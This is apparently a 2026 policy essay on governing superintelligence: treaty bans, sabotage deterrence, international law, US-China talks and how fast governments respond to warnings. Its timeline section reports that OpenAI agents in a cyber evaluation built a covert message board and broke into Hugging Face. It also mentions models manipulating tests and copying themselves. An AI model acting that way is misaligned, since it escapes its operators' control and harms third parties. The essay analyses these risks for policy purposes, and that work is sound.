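Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that the ban would be narrow and that application-specific work in fields such as medicine could continue. They say only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They answer the objection that these measures would help authoritarian governments by arguing that an uncontrolled race could leave one to ten people in charge of the most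 powerful technology ever made.

In August 2025, the draft reasonably assumed that companies could keep running their existing models without bringing superintelligence much closer, but AI progress has since weakened that assumption. METR estimates that AI accounts for most of a large acceleration in Anthropic's research. A treaty signed now that stopped only training would leave developers with many automated researchers. Inspectors would have to check how models were being used as well as what was being trained, which the draft accepts would be more invasive.

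The steps against violators are weakest against the United States and China, where they matter most. The Council would act only by consensus, so either country could block a joint response to its own violation. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and means of retaliation against the other. The consensus rule could also make the ban hard to lift, since either country could refuse. Researchers might need more capable models to learn how to control them, so the ban could delay the evidence needed to end it. The draft allows for a globally monitored project eventually, but that project would have to start before anyone was sure it was safe.

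### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers could restrain one another without such a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project for fear that the state would dominate them or lose control of the AI. A state that expected sabotage would not start such a project.

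The sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival would begin by spying, then covertly corrupt training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments tell each other what the steps are, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

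The threat of sabotage reduces a violator's chance of collecting the prize, so a smaller penalty can satisfy the compliance condition. But sabotage often only delays a project. Suppose a project needs 12 months of work and each successful attack destroys four months of it. Three attacks a year would stall it indefinitely, while two would let it gain four months a year and finish in three years. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them.

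Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, find the nuclear analogy weak. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and a state can be fairly sure it could retaliate, whereas the line that would justify sabotaging an AI project is vague and the sabotage might fail. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) makes the related objection that although rivals can count chips and data centres, these are poor guides to progress if the decisive advance is an algorithm. Hendrycks and Khoja defend deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that it can work without perfect information.

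Imperfect information may be enough to frighten a rival, but it also makes mistakes more likely. In the earlier example of 10,000 projects, only 15% of first alarms were real. A government that bombed a data centre on a first alarm alone would probably be attacking an innocent project, perhaps in a country with nuclear weapons. The threat of bombing would also encourage developers to scatter and hide their computers, which makes inspection harder. The draft treaty instead asks states to gather their chips at known sites, partly because the chips would be easier to disable there.

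### The law on using force

An October post on the blog Future of Citizenship, *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (2026), discusses when international law permits a state to use force to stop a rogue AI. The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state may also use force on another state's territory with that government's consent.

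A training run is not an armed attack, however dangerous the resulting model might be. Some governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that has not yet begun. They usually cite a test from the dispute over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American territory in 1837, which requires the need to act to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A project that might produce superintelligence in a year would not meet this test. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future threat, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously.

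The case is stronger once AI agents are causing deaths, for example by shutting down hospitals. Even then, the agents may belong to a private company whose government neither ordered the attack nor knew about it. The United States and some other countries claim a right to act when a government is "unwilling or unable" to stop an attack from its territory, but many states reject that doctrine.

States have more freedom to respond without force. If one member of a treaty breaks it, an injured member may take countermeasures, meaning proportionate steps that would otherwise be illegal. Suspending trade obligations could qualify. A cyber operation that interrupted a training run without physical damage might qualify too, though lawyers disagree about which cyber operations count as force. A state that never joined the treaty can't break it, so this argument wouldn't justify action against that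 state.

The draft treaty would commit its members to assist, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" against projects in non-member states. This commitment cannot make an otherwise illegal attack lawful, because the UN Charter overrides other treaties when they conflict. States could consent in advance to specified measures on their own territory, such as a remote switch that disables their chips. A shutdown that a government has already agreed to would also be much less likely than an air strike to start a war.

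### A pact without trust

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) calls for a narrower agreement than the draft treaty. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two governments can disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI as long as they agree that neither benefits from losing control of AI that can copy itself, evade oversight or help cause a biological disaster.

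Under this proposal, the two countries would decide in advance which warning signs should make developers slow down or pause. These could include rapid growth in AI's share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that both sides choose to comply.

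An early brake also reduces the gain from cheating. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a state, and ignoring a three-month pause raises its chance of getting there first by two percentage points. The gain from cheating is 20, so with a 50% chance of getting caught, a penalty just above 40 is enough to deter it. If the only limit were a ban on the last step, and taking that step guaranteed superintelligence, cheating would gain the state the full 1,000 and the penalty would have to exceed 2,000. Many small brakes are easier to enforce than one ban at the end, as long as each state expects the others to obey the later brakes too.

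The Financial Action Task Force, where Wagman once chaired a risk group, offers a model for the penalty. This intergovernmental body sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. It has no power to punish those countries, but banks everywhere treat their transactions as risky. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that being on the milder of its two lists cuts the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP. A similar list for AI could make chip suppliers and cloud companies wary of a country. It would work less well against the United States or China, which many of those companies cannot afford to lose as customers.

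Many of Wagman's warning signs depend on developers' internal data. The resident evaluators that Amodei proposed could supply some of this data from US companies, but Wagman points out that they could not tell the US government what is happening in China.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before a summit with President Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Within hours, Xi said beside him at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

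Officials were more cooperative in private. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, although officials had discussed the subject in Geneva in May 2024. A notification channel would cover only the first step of the response ladder.

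China is publicly friendlier to international rules, but it has its own suspicions. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China's rise. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

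Chip export controls are the best tool for enforcing a treaty, but also the one China most resents. Roytburg lists looser American controls among Xi's main requests at the summit. Thorbecke would keep safety talks separate from that economic contest, so that neither side uses catastrophic risks as leverage. The draft treaty would link the two by giving China easier access to chips in return for letting inspectors see how it uses them. China would not get the same access to chipmaking machines, since a state could use them to build up its own supply of chips and then leave the treaty. Beijing might well see that as another form of containment.

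Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in the November 2026 elections and take over in January 2027, but the Trump administration will still conduct US diplomacy. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas could force companies to reveal more about their incidents and automated research. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judges strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

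Congress is more likely to impose duties on American companies than to bring about an international ban. A treaty needs a president willing to submit it and the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so the United States would sign before then only if he changed his mind. He might do so after a serious incident, or if China made an offer that he wanted to be seen accepting.

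### A coalition without either power

The countries that signed the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration could still act without the United States and China. Their main sources of leverage are their markets and their place in the chip supply chain.

If a coalition's members accounted for 30% of a developer's €20 billion in annual sales, shutting the developer out of their markets would cost it €6 billion a year. That threat would be enough to enforce incident reports, inspections and short suspensions. Members could also set conditions for any data centre in their territory. But a company that expected to gain €500 billion from a forbidden training run would accept the lost sales, especially if its government covered part of the loss.

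The supply chain looks like stronger leverage. The Netherlands and Japan signed the Paris Declaration. The Netherlands has ASML, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and machines that chip factories need. The coalition would control most of the chain only if Taiwan and South Korea, which makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory, also joined. Even then, it could cut off only new chips, machines and spare parts. Existing data centres would keep running.

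Using this leverage against Washington would be risky. ASML's most advanced machines rely on light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate against the company directly. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depend on American military support. The coalition would have less to withhold from China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has already kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China.

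The coalition could do more about other countries and companies. It could refuse chips and equipment to a third country that hosted a forbidden project, and stop developers from moving there to escape stricter laws. It could also require OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over logs within three days of an incident as a condition of continuing to sell to its members. If either company refused to halt a training run in Texas, the coalition could close its markets to that company, but only the United States could order the data centre to stop.

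## Would a response to warning signs come too late?

Even a government with the power to stop a training run might use it too late. Critics of conditional commitments argue that governments take months or years to respond to a warning, and that AI may not give them that long. A reactive mechanism works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time from the first sign to irreversible harm

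A smoke alarm is useful because people can usually leave a house before a fire spreads through it, but it would be useless against an explosion. People disagree about whether a loss of control over AI would be more like a fire or an explosion.

### What a two-year delay would cost

On 1 July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on the technology's risks and benefits. The panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Over any delay, complexity therefore grows by a factor of

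2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose governments take two years to respond to a warning. If the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, it would grow about 11-fold in that time. If it doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold. Suppose also that complexity means the length of a task, and that a model can do one day of skilled work when the warning comes. By the time governments act, its successors could do between two weeks and three months of work without help.

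A 64-fold increase in complexity does not make a model 64 times as dangerous. The danger might hardly change for a year and then jump, for example when models learn to copy themselves onto other people's servers. Growth in complexity might also slow, since the panel expects shortages of energy and good data to constrain it. But governments would have to plan for both the fast and slow ends of the range, because nobody can tell them in advance how fast growth will be.

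### The response to the July intrusion

The best recent measurement of how long everyone takes comes from the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff see an agent using an improvised message board | About −40 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity | −10 |
| 7 July | Agents start to build the message board that leads to the attack | 0 |
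| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the last agents | 6 |
| 19 July | OpenAI's alarm goes off | 12 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its agents were responsible | 14 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish full accounts | 50 |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief | 76 |
| 9 November | Nine states and several companies sign the Paris Declaration | 125 |

The earliest entries come from OpenAI's own technical report. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that responders traced the June alert to agents using a message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. So OpenAI had detected the problem ten days before the agents began the July operation, but it had no rule requiring a halt after such an alert. The company has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

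OpenAI made its public admission on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, and PYMNTS covered it that day in *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Governments acted only after that. Thirty members of the US House of Representatives sent OpenAI 23 questions on day 34, according to 80,000 Hours, and in early September the congressman who led them was still calling the answers insufficient.

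The Paris Declaration took 125 days, or 166 counting from late May. The Government of the Netherlands' text refers to the urgency of "tangible and immediate results", but the declaration imposes no binding duties. Nine days after Canada signed it, Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) reported that the Canadian prime minister still saw a gap in global governance. The UN panel's estimate implies that task complexity grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2 over those 125 days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which became the top model on Epoch AI's index, on the day leaders met in Paris.

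OpenAI, the company most directly involved, moved faster than any government. By 26 August it had quarantined the main model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and put its largest planned training run on hold. But it acted voluntarily and could resume whenever it liked.

Governments would probably take less than the 125 days in a worse emergency, since the attack did little lasting harm and nobody was working to a deadline. But a binding agreement takes much longer than that, because governments still haven't produced one.

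### Older treaties

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the usual example of a successful response to a scientific warning. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying ozone. In May 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, 28 months after that report and 13 years after the theory.

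They could take 13 years because CFCs do their damage slowly and ozone re-forms once the chlorine has gone. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066. A released AI model would not disappear over time as the chlorine does.

Two features of the protocol would still suit AI. First, governments signed it before anyone had confirmed what caused the ozone hole, while the decisive aircraft measurements were still under way. Second, they made its limits easy to tighten. A two-thirds vote can cut the permitted amount of a chemical the protocol already covers, and the new limit binds every member without a new treaty. In 1990 members used this power to turn a planned 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out.

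The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has fared much worse. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in April 1954, a month after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

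The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect because negotiators gave dozens of states a veto over its entry into force, not because tests were too hard to detect. Its monitoring network has operated for years anyway, and it detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

An earlier and narrower treaty shows that nuclear powers can move quickly after a fright. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, and on 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been negotiating since 1958, and they reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which they couldn't agree how to verify.

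| Warning and response | Delay | Growth in AI task complexity over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| July intrusion to Paris Declaration | 4 months | 1.5 to 2 times |
| Chernobyl to the convention on notifying accidents | 5 months | 1.6 to 2.4 times |
| Missile crisis to partial test ban | 9 months | 2.4 to 4.8 times |
| Report of the ozone hole to Montreal Protocol | 28 months | 16 to 128 times |

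The quick responses either required little of anyone or drew on years of earlier talks. A halt to frontier training would demand major concessions, and talks on one have not begun.

### If AI speeds up AI research

These figures assume a steady doubling time, which may be optimistic. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If the whole field sped up as much, the doubling time would fall to 2 to 3.5 months, and a two-year delay would mean growth by a factor of about 116 to 4,096.

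Progress could also keep accelerating. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of software efficiency lets a developer run twice as many of them on the same chips. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last, but twice as many AI systems are working on it, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long.

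If the first doubling takes four months, a 64-fold improvement takes the following time:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for six doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 57 months |
| 1 | The same | 24 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 18 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 12 months |

The outcome depends on whether *r* is above or below 1, and researchers have only rough evidence about that. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a more detailed model of this kind, with wide ranges for three unknowns: how much full automation would speed up research at first, the value of *r*, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden guessed that there was a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance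 that it would compress more than ten.

If AI advanced at three times its normal pace, it would make about a year's worth of ordinary progress in the 125 days between the intrusion and the Paris Declaration. A response as slow as the Montreal Protocol would come after seven years' worth.

The main reason to doubt these models is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and the supply of chips doesn't double just because the software has improved. Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up is consistent with this doubt, while the speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against it. However, the estimates assume fully automated research, which neither company has yet achieved.

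### The closing window

Governments could lose the ability to stop a dangerous project long before it hurts anyone, so the deadline for acting might come well before irreversible harm. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how that could happen. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do the drafters of the treaty against superintelligence, and assumes that governments might one day want a regime like the one they propose.

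The paper describes 15 pathways by which governments could lose the option and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The pathways concern four capacities that governments could lose.

| Capacity | How governments could lose it | Chance of recovery, on Barnett's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the chips | Smuggling, sales to many small buyers, secret stockpiles, a more scattered supply chain | Difficult |
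| Keeping a compute limit meaningful | Better algorithms, new methods, training across many small clusters | Almost impossible for algorithms and methods, difficult for scattered training |
| Keeping a dangerous model out of use | A developer trains it, someone publishes or steals it, or it spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Agreeing to act | Economic dependence on AI, company lobbying, refusal of inspections, war between the United States and China | Difficult for dependence and war, otherwise reversible |

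The third loss is the most abrupt, and it comes once a frontier model has been trained. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train the model, but anyone can run the finished model on a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and developers save many copies during ordinary training. A government that ordered a company to delete a model could not prove to a rival that no copy had survived. States would then have to watch how people use small clusters as well as large ones. If the model could also spread without human help, only desperate options would remain. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet, either of which might fail.

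Better algorithms would weaken the limit more gradually. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, the limit would fail after a 1,000-fold gain, because the model could then be trained on 100 chips, a cluster inspectors would struggle to find. That gain would take about 20 months at the fastest estimated rate and a little over six years at the slowest.

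Barnett gives no dates and argues that nobody can. Researchers do not know how much smuggling is too much, or how to predict a model's capabilities before training it. Because there is no reliable indicator of the point of no return, Barnett advises governments to act early. The advice is sound, but the same reasoning would have supported acting in 2024 and will support it in any later year, so it doesn't help a government choose between this year and next.

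The paper also defines a dangerous model very broadly, including any model that could substantially help to build a catastrophic one, or that somebody could modify to do so. Barnett, like the draft treaty, treats existing models as safe to keep running. The speed-up at Anthropic has weakened that assumption, so the least demanding version of the plan, in which nobody ever trains a dangerous model, may no longer be possible. Governments willing to accept less certainty, for example by relying on liability, would need far fewer of these measures and would have less to lose.

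### Do warning shots lead to action?

Many people who accept the timing problem still expect a frightening incident to be the main thing that persuades states to act. States rarely give up something valuable because of a forecast. The Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl each led within months to agreements that years of argument had failed to produce.

The July intrusion did change American politics. According to 80,000 Hours, it was followed by an oversight letter from House Democrats, a Senate investigation under the Republican Josh Hawley, a pledge by more than 100 companies to cooperate against AI-driven cyberattacks, and a bill to ban superintelligence. None of these yet restricts what a developer may build. In a YouGov poll in mid-September, half of Americans said they were concerned that AI would end the human race.

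People can also draw different lessons from the same event. Tucker and colleagues saw the attack as corporate misbehaviour, while the UN panel saw it as a case of misaligned agents. Someone who agrees with Tucker and colleagues will want to sue OpenAI rather than negotiate with China. Ten weeks after the attack, at the UN, President Trump rejected global control of AI.

Waiting for a warning shot works only if the warning comes before a disaster and governments respond in time. Suppose each year brings a 50% chance of an incident serious enough to make governments act but not to cripple them, and a 10% chance of an irreversible disaster. Ignoring years with both, the warning comes first five times out of six (83%). If governments then need two years to act, they have an 81% chance of avoiding disaster in that time, so the strategy succeeds 67% of the time. Cutting the response time to three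 months raises the success rate to 81%. Even an instant response would succeed only 83% of the time, because disaster comes first in the remaining cases.

The numbers are invented, and they rest on the generous assumption that the response ends the danger and on a constant yearly risk. More capable models would presumably raise that risk, and a slow response would then do even worse.

### Preparing before the alarm

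Most of the delay in 2026 was time spent making decisions. By day 14 everyone knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, but governments took another 111 days to work out what to say about it. They would have needed much less time if states had already agreed on who reports, who investigates and what a director may suspend, as in the response ladder.

Most of Barnett's recommendations are preparation of this kind. Governments would locate existing stockpiles of chips and require new chips to report their location. They would encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips, so the hardware stays where inspectors can visit. They would keep chipmaking equipment away from countries unlikely to accept inspection, pay for research on monitoring, and make developers report capabilities and incidents. The United States and China could start by telling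 each other where their main AI data centres are. None of these steps would stop a training run today, and a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would lose little by taking them.

Preparation also takes time, however. Location-reporting chips would cover only new hardware, and the monitoring devices would have to withstand attack by a state. Scientific assessment is also slower than AI development. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. If a body reported once a year, the complexity of tasks AI can complete would grow by a factor of 3 to 8 between reports.

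Preparing for a ban can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Barnett warns that a state expecting a ban might stockpile unmonitored chips beforehand. Governments would do better to start tracking chips before they threaten to ban their use.

### Slowing down without an alarm

A pacing rule applies all the time, so it doesn't need a warning sign to trigger it. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. 80,000 Hours counts 1,386 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. On 12 September, Amodei argued in an essay that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman agreed.

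Amodei's later plan makes this concrete, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. The effect of a fixed wait depends on how fast development is going:

| Time to build the next model | Generations per year with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 15 days | 24 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

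The wait barely slows development at today's pace, but it would slow it considerably if AI research sped up dramatically. Even if building a new model took no time, a developer could complete only about six generations a year with the shorter wait and four with the longer. This limit would apply without anyone having to notice the acceleration or agree on its cause.

The wait would also give investigators time to find out what a model does. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, and Anthropic corrected its explanation of its break-ins within about two months of publishing it, so both would fit within 90 days.

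A company could get around the rule by making each generation a bigger step. Somebody must also decide which models are "much stronger", so the rule would still need a threshold and would still lead to arguments about measurement. An American law would not slow a Chinese developer. And a pace that is safe for most models might be too fast for a dangerous one.

### Prohibition now

Others conclude that governments should not wait for warning signs. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

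Legislators took up the idea after the July intrusion. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence the same month. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". In July, António Guterres had also told governments "do not wait" on shared rules for AI, though he did not ask for a ban (UN News, 2026).

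The strongest argument for a ban is that it keeps development stopped while evidence is slow or uncertain, whereas a trigger lets development continue. Under the 2025 statement, developers would therefore have every reason to produce the missing evidence quickly. According to The Express Tribune, the UN panel says that policymakers need robust evidence to regulate well, but that the evidence tends to lag behind the technology.

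A ban reduces the timing problem but does not remove it. Governments will have already decided that the project is forbidden, which saves some time, but they still have to detect a violation and stop it. They also have to adopt the ban first, and the history of the nuclear test ban suggests how long that can take when the strongest states are reluctant.

Acting too early also has drawbacks. A long pause would delay medical advances and research on controlling advanced systems, and legislators might set the wrong limit, as the EU did with its compute threshold. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, the first training run after it ends could produce a sudden leap in capabilities rather than gradual progress, leaving less warning than before. The draft treaty restricts research and chip production partly to prevent this, but these restrictions make the ban considerably more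 expensive.

Governments can reverse a premature ban more easily than a catastrophe, which favours erring on the early side. The strength of this argument depends on the probability of the catastrophe, and the two camps' estimates of that probability were always far apart.

### When a reactive mechanism could be fast enough

A slow response can still be in time if governments set the trigger low enough. If a certain level of capability is dangerous, the threshold has to be no higher than

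dangerous level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

If governments took three months to respond, the UN panel's doubling times imply that they could wait until models reached 59% to 74% of the dangerous level. If they took two years, they would have to act at 2% to 9% of it. Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, but models may already have passed a threshold that low. If the response is slow enough, a trigger therefore amounts to a ban that should start now. Much of the disagreement between supporters of triggers and supporters of prohibition is about how quickly governments can move.

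If governments are willing to let capabilities double, at most, between the first warning sign and the response, they have four to seven months to act. If AI research makes progress three times as fast, they have about six to ten weeks, which leaves no time to negotiate. The agreement would therefore have to settle the threshold, the evidence and the first measures beforehand, and those measures would have to take effect unless somebody blocks them. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are. A pacing rule would give governments more time. The dangerous model would also have to be on computers that someone can reach and switch off, so the trigger must come before a developer releases it, and preferably before training ends.

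A narrow suspension could meet these conditions. Under the response ladder, OpenAI's cyber tests could have stopped on 17 July, ten days after the agents started work on their message board, or in June if the alert on 27 June had triggered a duty to report. A general halt could be that quick only if the United States and China had agreed on its terms in advance and had rehearsed the halt often enough for each to believe the other would stop too.
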